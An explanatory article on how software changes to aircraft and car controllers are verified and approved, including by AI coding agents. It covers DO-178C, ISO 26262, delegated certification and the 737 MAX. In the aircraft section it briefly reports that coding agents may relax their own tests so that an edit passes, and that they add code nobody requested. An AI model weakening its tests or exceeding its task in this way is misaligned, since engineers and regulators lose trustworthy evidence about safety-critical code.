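# Who must approve software changes to self-modifying controllers in aircraft, cars and medical devices

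## Controllers, kinds of self-modification and the meaning of sign-off

A controller is the software and hardware that reads sensors and commands a physical device, such as an aircraft's control surfaces, a car's brakes or a drug pump. Because a fault in a controller can kill, manufacturers build its software as a fixed version, gather evidence about that version, and change it only through a procedure in which identifiable people check the change and take responsibility for it. Software that changes itself fits this procedure badly, and so, in a different way, does software that an AI system has rewritten. People call both "self-modifying" and use "sign-off" for several kinds of approval, so they can easily misunderstand each other when they argue about who must approve what.

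### One cycle of a controller

The computer that moves an airliner's elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, is a controller. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes such a system as a closed loop. The controller receives a command from outside and drives an actuator, the actuator moves the physical system, and a sensor feeds the response back to the controller.

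On each pass round the loop, a gyroscope measures how fast the nose is rising or falling. The reading contains vibration and electrical noise, so the software smooths it with a filter, which blends each new reading with earlier ones. The software then subtracts the filtered rate from the rate the pilot or autopilot has commanded and multiplies the difference by a gain, a number that sets how strongly the controller responds. The result goes to a hydraulic actuator, which moves the elevator. The aircraft begins to pitch, and the gyroscope measures the new motion on the next pass.

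Each output of a controller affects its next input, so old data are dangerous. A controller acting on a late reading keeps applying a correction after the aircraft has begun to recover, and with enough delay its corrections reinforce the oscillation they should damp. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical systems, makes the general point that the same command can have different physical consequences in different states, so nobody can judge a command on its own.

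In a conventional controller, engineers choose the gains and filter coefficients during design and then freeze them. They do this because safety assurance, as Wilkinson and colleagues explain, rests on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. Engineers test the controller with those fixed values, so if a gain later changes, some of the results may no longer hold. The reference point for every later change is therefore the baseline, the exact version of software, data and documents that last received approval.

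An Airbus A320 case from late 2025 shows how exact a baseline is. On 30 October, the A320 operating JetBlue flight 1230 briefly pitched down without a command. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that a software update in one of the onboard computers had made the aircraft susceptible to this. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which clarifies an emergency order of November 2025, identifies the affected elevator and aileron computer by part number and version, L104, and names L103+ as a serviceable replacement. In the worst case it describes, an elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Airlines had to make the change before the next flight, except for a few ferry flights without passengers. According to ch-aviation (2025), the order affected around 6,000 aircraft, and the software fix essentially reversed the recent update. This was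 possible because the earlier version had been identified and recorded.

### A small change to a filter

One hypothetical change will serve as an example for aircraft, cars and medical devices. An AI system that writes code proposes a new filter for a sensor signal, such as an aircraft's pitch rate, a car's wheel speed or the pressure in an infusion pump's line. The filter cuts the delay from 20 to 8 milliseconds but lets more noise through.

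A common filter works by a one-line rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (new reading − old estimate)

The coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. Raising it makes the estimate respond faster but lets more noise through. If a reading arrives every millisecond, the delay for slow movements is (1 − α)/α milliseconds, which is 20 milliseconds for the old filter (α = 1/21) and 8 for the new one (α = 1/9). If the noise in each reading is random and independent of the last, the filter passes a fraction α/(2 − α) of its variance. This fraction is 1/41 for the old filter and 1/17 for the new one, so the typical size of the remaining noise grows by about 55%.

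Cutting the lag from 20 milliseconds to 8 leaves the loop further from oscillation. For a motion that repeats twice a second, the lag falls from about 14 degrees of the 360-degree cycle to about 6. However, the controller multiplies the extra noise by its gain and passes it to the actuator, which may chatter and wear. An alarm that reads the same signal may trip when nothing is wrong. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the gain, the actuator and every other function that uses the signal, and a reviewer who sees only the edited line can see none of these.

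### Three things that go by the name of self-modification

The same coefficient could change in three ways, and they give a human approver very different opportunities.

In-service adaptation means that a controller changes its own parameters while it operates. Suppose the elevator computer measured how well the aircraft was following commands and raised α whenever the response grew sluggish. The source code would stay the same, but a number in memory would change. Wilkinson and colleagues call a system fully adaptive if it makes such changes continuously and partially adaptive if it makes them only at intervals. In either case, nobody can ordinarily inspect the new version beforehand, because the controller uses the new value on the next pass through its loop. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls this "learning AI" and concludes that nobody can qualify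 each version, so assurance has to address the learning itself. Engineers also can't predict an adaptive system's performance unless they know its learning history, so two aircraft that left the factory with identical software might behave differently a year later.

A controller can change its parameters during operation without being adaptive in this sense. Many flight controls look up their gains by airspeed in a table that engineers worked out at the design stage. A filter that switched between 1/21 and 1/9 at a set speed would work the same way, and a reviewer could test both settings and the switch between them.

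Retraining replaces a learned model with one trained on newer data, which the manufacturer then installs as an update. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a simple example, a neural network that the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates trained to turn fuel-sensor signals into a fuel level. The developers checked its output against separate verification data and then froze it, after which it raised much the same operational concerns as a conventional design. Retraining such a model changes all its learned weights at once. Each new version exists before it goes into use, and the FAA expects it to go through safety assurance, which limits how often updates can be released.

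But engineers can inspect a new model only in a limited sense. They can run it against test data for as long as they like, but a network may contain thousands of weights that nobody can trace to a requirement. If the pitch-rate filter were a small neural network, retraining might cut its delay to 8 milliseconds and also alter its response to some rare vibration, and engineers could not trace that change to a line of code. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US research project, still recommended developing new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

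An AI-proposed code change is an edit to source code that an AI system writes and submits for build, test and release. The edit creates a new version of the software, which a person can read. The controller in the aircraft keeps running the old version until somebody installs the new one. In the filter example, the edit might be one line long.

Most edits are longer, and they can arrive faster than people can read them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Of the 202 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

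Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) report in *Generation and Verification* that developers of safety-critical car software review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before they commit it. Wei and Zhu (2026) go further in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, arguing that code accepted with minimal review has no path to certification. If they are right, AI-proposed changes to a brake or elevator controller can proceed only as fast as they can be checked, however quickly the AI system writes them.

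*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of improvement into generating candidate changes, selecting one, and committing it to the system. During in-service adaptation, the controller does all three itself. In retraining, an algorithm generates the new weights and the manufacturer decides whether to install them. With an AI-proposed code change, the AI system generates the edit, and the company chooses how much of the selecting and committing to leave to people. This last case is only loosely called self-modification, because the AI system that writes the code is separate from the controller that runs it. The term would be nearly accurate if the company let an agent merge and install its own edits.

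### What sign-off consists of

Four terms recur in every sector. A *hazard* is a condition of the product that could lead to harm, such as an elevator that moves without a command. An *assurance level* is a grade, based on how bad a failure would be, that determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Aviation uses levels A (catastrophic failure) to E (no safety effect), while the car industry uses ASIL A to D, with D the most demanding. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Change impact analysis* identifies which requirements, code, tests and hazards a change could affect, and so which checks to repeat. For the filter, it would list every function that reads the signal.

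"Sign-off" on the filter could then refer to any of five acts:

1. Verifying. An engineer shows that the new filter meets its stated requirements, for instance that the delay really is 8 milliseconds and that the noise stays under the limit. Whether the limit was a sensible one is a separate question, which engineers call validation.
2. Independently assessing. Somebody who did not produce the filter examines the work. At higher assurance levels this person may also have to answer to different management.
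3. Releasing. The manufacturer decides that the version may go onto products in use or for sale.
4. Authorising. A regulator or approval body permits the manufacturer to market or operate the product, or to make the change.
5. Bearing legal responsibility. A company or person answers in law if the filter causes harm.

One engineer in a small firm might both verify the filter and sign the release. A regulator might authorise it without reading the code, and the person who is legally responsible may have had no part in the technical work. An argument that "a human must approve" AI-written code is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether "approve" means verifying the code, signing its release, authorising it or taking legal responsibility for it.

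AI systems can do some verification work, such as writing and running tests, but independent assessment is harder to hand over to them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* warns that coding agents may modify their own tests. An agent that shortened the filter's delay and also relaxed the noise test would have verified nothing. Zinovyeva and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services and the car supplier AUMOVIO, argue that the model that wrote a piece of code is badly placed to judge whether the code needs scrutiny. They gave developers a separate checking tool that a person can run on any code at any time. In a two-week pilot with nine developers, it was the most popular of three tools.

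Their results also show that passing a check may prove little. AI-generated C code scored better on their pattern checkers than production code written by AUMOVIO's engineers. The researchers attributed this to the checkers' scoring criteria and did not claim that the AI-generated code was of higher quality.

The FAA states in its roadmap that AI "is not accountable for anything" and that legal responsibility lies with the designer and maintainer, unless the law places it elsewhere. Companies also remain responsible for their products and for showing compliance, however they create the documents and code. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) finds this compatible with heavy use of AI in engineering, because safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the output within an approved process. This describes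 the principle fairly, but it is less help when a week's output is 15,000 lines, because the qualified person may sign without having been able to verify very much of it.

### Evidence and permission

Permission to sell or operate a product comes from law and from regulators. DO-178C, which covers airborne software, and ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, are standards for producing evidence. Engineers often describe software as "DO-178C certified" or "ISO 26262 compliant", but these labels don't by themselves mean that the product may be sold or operated.

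The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the guidance in DO-178C as a set of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met. It accepts the standard as one means of complying with the airworthiness regulations and states that others are possible, but an applicant who uses the standard must follow it in all applicable respects. Its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), takes the same position and adds that EASA must approve any alternative. Permission is given through certificates. A type certificate records that a design meets the requirements, while a separate airworthiness certificate permits an aircraft to operate, as the textbook *Airworthiness* points out.

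In the United States, the regulator gives no such permission in advance for cars. Federal law forbids the sale of a vehicle that does not meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and it requires the manufacturer, rather than the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to certify compliance (NHTSA, 2020). The agency's power applies later. Manufacturers must report safety defects, notify owners and provide a remedy, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026).

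The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future modifications in its marketing application and can later make them without submitting another. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers these plans for devices with AI functions. The faster filter could therefore need a regulator's approval in an aircraft and the manufacturer's own certification in an American car. In an infusion pump, an authorisation that the FDA granted years earlier might already cover it.

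## Aircraft software: independent checking and delegated approval

Many people handle a change to an airliner's elevator-control software before it is used in flight, and most of them work for the aircraft's manufacturer or its suppliers. The standard DO-178C specifies what they check and when someone other than the author must do the checking. Aviation law determines who may approve the result, and it lets regulators delegate much of that work to employees of the companies they regulate.

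### Levels, objectives and independence

DO-178C descends from a document published in 1982. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind the standard, traces its five levels to a 1992 rewrite. The aircraft maker's safety assessment sets the level before DO-178C applies, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

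| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independence | Of these, verification / quality assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | 25 / 5 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 13 / 5 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 0 / 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 0 / 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

These widely quoted totals match the sums of the ten tables of objectives in the standard's Annex A. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but six times as many that require independence. At level C, independence applies only to quality assurance, whose staff check that the engineers followed their own plans. At level A, someone other than the author must also confirm that the source code matches the design, that the test procedures are correct and that the tests cover the requirements.

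Under DO-178C, independent verification means that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it. The verifier can be an immediate colleague, and a tool can perform the equivalent of a human check. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to get faults corrected. Even at level A, the standard does not require the checker to come from another company or from the government.

In the filter example, the engineer who asked the AI system for a faster filter and accepted its edit could not also sign the independent code review, but a second engineer on the same team could. Whether a second AI system could sign it depends on tool qualification, which a companion standard, DO-330, covers.

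### From a requirement to a line of code

The checks depend on traceability: recorded links that let a reviewer follow each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. At level A, the links run through four layers: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*).

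For the pitch-rate filter, the chain might look like this:

1. The system requirement limits the delay in the pitch-rate signal to 10 milliseconds.
2. A high-level software requirement calls for a filter that meets this limit and keeps the remaining noise below a stated value.
3. A low-level requirement gives the formula and sets α to 1/9.
4. One line of source code carries out the formula.
5. A test feeds the filter a signal that jumps from 0 to 1. The first output must be 0.111 and the eighth 0.610.

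With the old coefficient of 1/21, the same test would give 0.048 and 0.323, so it would reveal whether an engineer had installed the wrong value. Other tests would feed the filter missing or absurd readings, because DO-178C also requires evidence that the software handles abnormal inputs.

Following the links upwards also catches code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the AI system had also added a line that discards any reading far from the previous one. The line may look sensible, but it could hide a real and violent pitching motion. Zietsman points out that code without a requirement counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly. The engineers must remove the line or write a requirement for it, and DO-178C obliges them to pass any requirement they add to the people responsible for the safety assessment. This old rule suits AI-written code well because coding agents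 often add more than anyone asked for.

Level D requires much less of this chain. Its objectives concern the high-level requirements and the finished program, so the developer can test the program without examining its internal structure. EASA therefore excludes Level D source code from the data that define the approved design.

### Why learned components break the chain

Several objectives at levels A to C make sense only if a person can connect particular lines of code to what they are intended to do. These objectives require the source code to comply with and trace to the low-level requirements, and the tests to cover those requirements and exercise the code's structure.

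Engineers can't trace a neural network's weights to requirements as they can lines of code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage measures also lose their value, because a single test can exercise every neuron.

Zietsman attributes the breakdown to AI systems being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. That is true of a chatbot that samples its words at random, but not of the networks that aircraft makers want to certify. A frozen model on suitable hardware can be deterministic, according to a glossary from the aviation news service The Air Current, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe such models' outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". Engineers can repeat a test on a frozen network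 and get the same answer each time, but they lack the written chain of reasons that would tell them what to expect in cases they did not test.

One learned component has a route to approval at level D. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The FAA handled it through an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how a novel design will comply. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results, and the FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network was held to the normal standard of rigour.

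The choice of level D limited the risk, since the pilot makes the decision. It probably also made the argument easier, because level D has no objectives for tracing source code to low-level requirements. The case is therefore weak evidence that a learned filter in the elevator loop could follow the same route.

### Applicants, designees and approved organisations

In the United States, the FAA is ultimately responsible for the safety of civil aircraft designs. It certifies aircraft types under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, and airliners must meet the standards in Part 25 (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). The applicant, the company seeking approval, must show that its design complies and certify this in writing.

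Under DO-178C, an applicant needs to send the regulator only a plan for the software's certification, an index that identifies the exact version, and a summary of what the developer accomplished. The applicant must make the rest, including the code and test results, available on request. Regulators can therefore read the line of code that changes α, but they are not required to.

US law also lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and the issue of certificates to qualified private persons. Some are designated engineering representatives, individuals who may be consultants or employees of the applicant. A representative with authority for software can review the data and sign a form stating that the data comply with the regulations. Others work within an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a company to run a unit that makes such findings. The company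 pays the unit's members, but they act for the FAA when they make a finding.

The FAA has long relied heavily on delegation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that designees carried out more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. Boeing's ODA unit later had around 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it. Supporters of delegation argue that the FAA could never hire enough specialists to replace designees, and that the people who know a flight-control computer best work for the firms that make it. Both points are hard to dispute, but delegation also exposes reviewers to commercial pressure from the company that pays them.

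EASA divides the work in a similar way but on a different legal basis. A company it approves acts in its own name, whereas a member of an American ODA unit represents the FAA. EASA issues a design organisation approval to a company that has shown it can design aircraft or their parts competently. The company must have people who verify its compliance documents independently of those who wrote them, and its head signs a declaration that the design complies. EASA decides how closely to involve itself in each project based on risk factors such as the novelty of the design and the company's past performance.

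### Major and minor changes

How a change is approved depends on whether it is major or minor. Under the US rule, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A company can approve a minor change using a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the FAA its data. For a major change, the company must submit the data, show compliance and get approval from the FAA or its delegate.

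EASA's definition is similar. Approved design organisations can classify their own changes and approve the minor ones, and some can also approve certain kinds of major change.

These definitions don't depend on how many lines of code change. EASA's guidance on classification treats a change to the executable code of level A or B software as major if a failure could have serious effects. The exception is a change that only varies a parameter within a range the developer has already verified for the previous approval. Moving the pitch-rate filter's α from 1/21 to 1/9 might count as minor if the original tests covered every α from 1/25 to 1/8, but it would be major if they covered only 1/21. A manufacturer that tests a range instead of a single value may therefore be able to classify later changes within that range as minor, but it must still approve each new value before an aircraft uses it.

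The FAA's AC 20-115D and EASA's harmonised text set out how to change software that regulators have already approved. The applicant first reviews the software's service history, including safety problems and open problem reports, and corrects any weaknesses in its development process. It then carries out a change impact analysis to establish what the change affects and what engineers must verify again, and summarises the analysis in the software plan or the accomplishment summary. A company that built its software under the earlier DO-178B may keep using its old processes if it has maintained the plans and tools, but it may not then claim that the software satisfies DO-178C.

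The applicant therefore uses its own analysis to decide how much of the old evidence still holds. If the analysis omits an alarm that reads the filtered signal, nobody will retest the alarm, and the summary sent to the regulator will still look complete.

For software that can be loaded on the aircraft, EASA requires protection against corrupt or partial loading and a way to check the part number afterwards. The design must also prevent anyone from inadvertently enabling the loading function during cruise or another safety-critical phase. These rules are written for software that is changed on the ground between flights, so it isn't obvious how they apply to a controller that changes its own parameters in flight.

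### Who signs for the filter at level A

Suppose that a supplier makes the elevator computer, that an AI system proposes the new α, and that the original tests covered only the old value. The change is major and the software is level A. Companies divide the work differently, but the signatures would come roughly in this order:

| Step | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI system's edit as a proposed change | Software engineer at the supplier | Same |
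| Approve the change impact analysis and the plan of work | Supplier's change control board, with the aircraft maker | Same |
| Review the code and check the tests | Engineers who did not write them | Same |
| Revise the aircraft's safety assessment | Safety engineer at the aircraft maker | Same |
| Confirm that the plans were followed and the version is complete | Supplier's quality assurance engineer | Same |
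| Declare that the change complies | Applicant's authorised signatory | Head of the design organisation |
| Check the showing of compliance | FAA engineer, individual designee or ODA unit member | Compliance verification engineer, plus EASA staff where EASA is involved |
| Approve the design change | FAA, or a delegate within its authority | EASA, or the design organisation if it holds the privilege |
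| Release the update to airlines | Aircraft maker | Same |
| Install it and sign the aircraft's record | Mechanic or repair station | Licensed maintenance engineer |

In this list, an AI system's only role is to propose the edit. DO-178C has no objective about who or what writes the code, so the edit is acceptable in principle if people and qualified tools can produce the evidence.

The signatories also know different things. The code reviewer can confirm in a minute that α is 1/9. Only the safety engineer is likely to ask what happens when 55% more noise reaches the actuator and the alarms, and that engineer relies on somebody else to report that the filter has changed. The FAA's approval comes near the end, when the documents describe finished work. A mistake in the original requirement can pass all the later checks, because each compares the software with that requirement.

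### Delegated approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed a failure of this kind. A Lion Air aircraft crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

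Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. The original design activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the nose angle and the load on the aircraft were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended the function to low speeds, removed the load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could then activate in ordinary flight based on readings from a single sensor.

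The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's ODA unit, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA had given MCAS little attention because Boeing had presented it as a limited-use modification of an existing system. Boeing later expanded the function but did not submit certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but the agency's key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

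Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about the scope of MCAS. The group removed mention of MCAS from its report, and pilots' manuals left it out.

Official inquiries blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in October 2019 that separate groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's implications hard to recognise. It also found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's ODA unit. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots, because Boeing had tested their reactions to an MCAS failure without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

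According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of a worrying simulator test result and did not tell the agency. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed a response within about four seconds.

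MCAS did what Boeing had specified, and none of these inquiries traced the crashes to code that departed from its requirements. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure, and only a catastrophic classification would have ruled out a design that one failed sensor could defeat. DO-178C does not protect against such a mistake, because it takes the requirements and the software level as given. Holloway and Graydon had observed before the first crash that the standard's argument depends on a separate safety process and on the system requirements.

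Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Applicants must now disclose safety-critical information about airliners, including the failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate certain findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The agency must also approve each member of an airliner maker's ODA unit, and managers who interfere with a member's work face civil penalties.

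The Act kept delegation and tried to protect the delegates better, but it only partly succeeded. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced interference, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that determine who is laid off.

The MCAS history suggests two tests for a signature approving the faster filter. The signatory must know about changes made after the first safety assessment, and must be able to refuse without risking their job. An AI system that revises a controller every week makes the first test harder to meet, because each revision can make the assessment behind earlier signatures out of date.

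### Rules for learned components in late 2026

Aviation does not yet have a finished standard for learned components. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write technical standards for the industry, has been working on one since 2019, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI.

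SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. A first ballot had brought in about 1,800 comments. The committee missed that target, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

The first edition will cover only frozen models, which do not learn in service, and only up to level C. The models must be trained offline by supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct answer for each training example. A learned pitch-rate filter at level A would therefore be excluded even if it were frozen. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, in a later edition, and expects to publish a study of the gaps in June 2027.

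The draft replaces the link from requirement to code with evidence about learning, an approach EASA calls learning assurance. Developers must set requirements for the data and the model, train and verify the model, and then show that it keeps its performance when they transfer it to the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about the draft's emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the finished model, with requirements for its precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in input. This disagreement matters for retraining because evidence about a process might carry over to a new version if the process stays the same, while measurements apply only to the version tested.

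EASA has gone further than the FAA towards general rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which would set common requirements for trustworthy AI across aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the framework to particular fields such as aircraft design and operations. It was due in 2026, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but had not appeared by September.

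In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it does not currently permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Models may learn offline, but manufacturers must introduce each update through a controlled and documented change, with a signature for each version. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits and opposes any rule that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority where safety is at stake.

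EASA (2026) released draft guidance for comment in June. It covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. The draft is a concept paper and does not give manufacturers permission to install such systems.

EASA has also addressed AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work, which would include a system that proposes code. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) suggested that such a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. It added that having a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and that regulators should ask whether the human's expected role is realistic.

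In June 2026 the FAA published a research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*. It examined ways to verify learned components and contain their errors during flight, and called for further work on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI systems interact. The project ended in September 2024, so its findings predate the coding agents now in use. The report gives applicants no new means of compliance, so in practice an American applicant with a learned component still has to negotiate an issue paper.

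### Aviation certification as a model for AI governance

Advocates of stricter AI governance often cite aviation as an example, and Zietsman's case is unusually specific. He concedes that DO-178C cannot simply be applied to AI systems, and proposes applying its discipline to the documents that direct them, such as a company's standing instructions to a coding agent. He wants each instruction linked to evidence that the agent has followed it. The document would define what counts as sufficient evidence, and would expire when circumstances change unless someone shows that it is still valid.

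This would be useful for the filter. A company might instruct its coding agent never to weaken a test. Under Zietsman's scheme, the document would also name the record showing whether any test had changed, and the company would have to review the instruction when it replaced the underlying model. This takes little work, and most engineers would recognise it as ordinary configuration control.

His evidence for a general gap is less convincing. He reports that 37% of AI governance documents fall below a quality threshold, but the figure comes from his own companion study, and he is promoting his framework for writing such documents. He also reasons that if aviation, the most rigorous sector, lacks these requirements for AI documents, less rigorous sectors must lack them "with certainty". That does not follow, and his survey contains evidence against it. In it, he identifies the FDA's predetermined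 change control plans for medical devices as the closest regulatory analogue in any sector to a document that states when its own validity ends.

A well-written instruction to a language model also gives less assurance than a well-written software requirement. Under DO-178C, requirements are traced to a program that engineers run and test, and the program will keep behaving as it did in the test. A language model may fail to follow an instruction that it followed before. A company's records could then trace every edit to an instruction even though the agent had done something else, so the company would still need to check each edit.

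It is also unclear how much of aviation's safety record is due to DO-178C. The standard's writers mostly left unstated why its evidence should justify its conclusions, and Holloway and Graydon found the reasons difficult to discern. Airlines also benefit from independent accident investigators, mandatory fault reporting, trained crews and regulators who can ground a fleet overnight. The faulty elevator software that appeared on the A320 in 2025 had already been through certification, and an emergency order removed it from service. A government that copied the standard's objectives and signatures without those powers would be relying on a process that failed to stop MCAS.

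The aviation method also starts from a known function on a known aircraft, which lets engineers work out how bad a failure would be. They can do this for an elevator computer or for a learned component with one narrow task. The maker of a general-purpose AI system cannot list all of the system's uses, so it has no comparable way to decide whether the system needs level A or level D scrutiny. A company that uses such a system to write elevator code can assign a level to the code instead.

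## Car software: internal release and outside approval of updates

Carmakers rate the possible failures of a brake controller under ISO 26262. At its top level, the standard requires the checker to be more independent of the author than DO-178C does, but every approval it requires can still come from inside the company. Whether anyone outside the company must also approve an update depends on the country.

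### Rating the brake filter

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) explains in the part on safety management. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and score three things:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, meaning how likely the car is to be in that situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability)
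- controllability, meaning how well the people involved could avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control)

A table in the standard converts the three scores into an ASIL. If none of the scores is zero, their sum gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM, for "quality management", and the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

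In the brake version of the filter example, the signal is wheel speed, which the anti-lock system compares with the speed of the car. A wheel that turns much too slowly is about to lock, so the system releases some of its brake pressure. Suppose the rim of a locking wheel slows by 50 metres per second every second. The old filter's 20-millisecond delay makes the reading 1 metre per second too high, while the new filter's 8-millisecond delay makes it 0.4 metres per second too high. At 72 km/h these errors are 5% and 2% of the car's speed, so the new filter lets the system detect a locking wheel sooner.

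But the new filter also lets through more noise, and a downward spike in the reading looks like a wheel starting to lock. If the controller reacts to the spike, it releases brake pressure on a wheel that was gripping well, and the car slows less than the driver intended.

Engineers can rate this hazard by considering a driver who brakes hard at 70 km/h behind slowing traffic. A collision could kill someone, so severity is S3. Drivers brake in traffic on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. The driver is already pressing the pedal and can do little else, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. Swerving while braking hard at 120 km/h is much rarer, so its exposure might be only E2, which would make it ASIL B. Engineers must give the hazard the worst grade they find, so it stays at ASIL D.

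Assessors can disagree about the scores. One could argue that the system would release the brake on only one wheel for a moment and that most drivers would still stop in time. If the others agreed, controllability would fall to C2 and the hazard to ASIL C, which requires less stringent checks. Boeing made a similar judgement when it classified MCAS as "major".

### Who may sign at ASIL B and at ASIL D

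ISO 26262 calls its independent checks confirmation measures. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, part of a series on electric parking brakes, describes the three kinds. Confirmation reviews check important documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety case, against the standard's requirements. A functional safety audit checks whether the engineers followed the required processes. A functional safety assessment uses the results of both to judge whether the safety measures are suitable and effective.

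The standard grades the independence of the person who carries out each check:

- I0: the company should carry out the check, and if it does, somebody other than the author must do it.
- I1: somebody other than the author must carry out the check.
- I2: the checker must come from a different team and report to a different direct superior.
- I3: the checker must come from a different department or organisation, independent of the authors' department in management, resources and authority to release.

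The required grade depends on the ASIL and on the check:

| Check | At ASIL B | At ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case | I1 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | I0 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | I0 | I3 |

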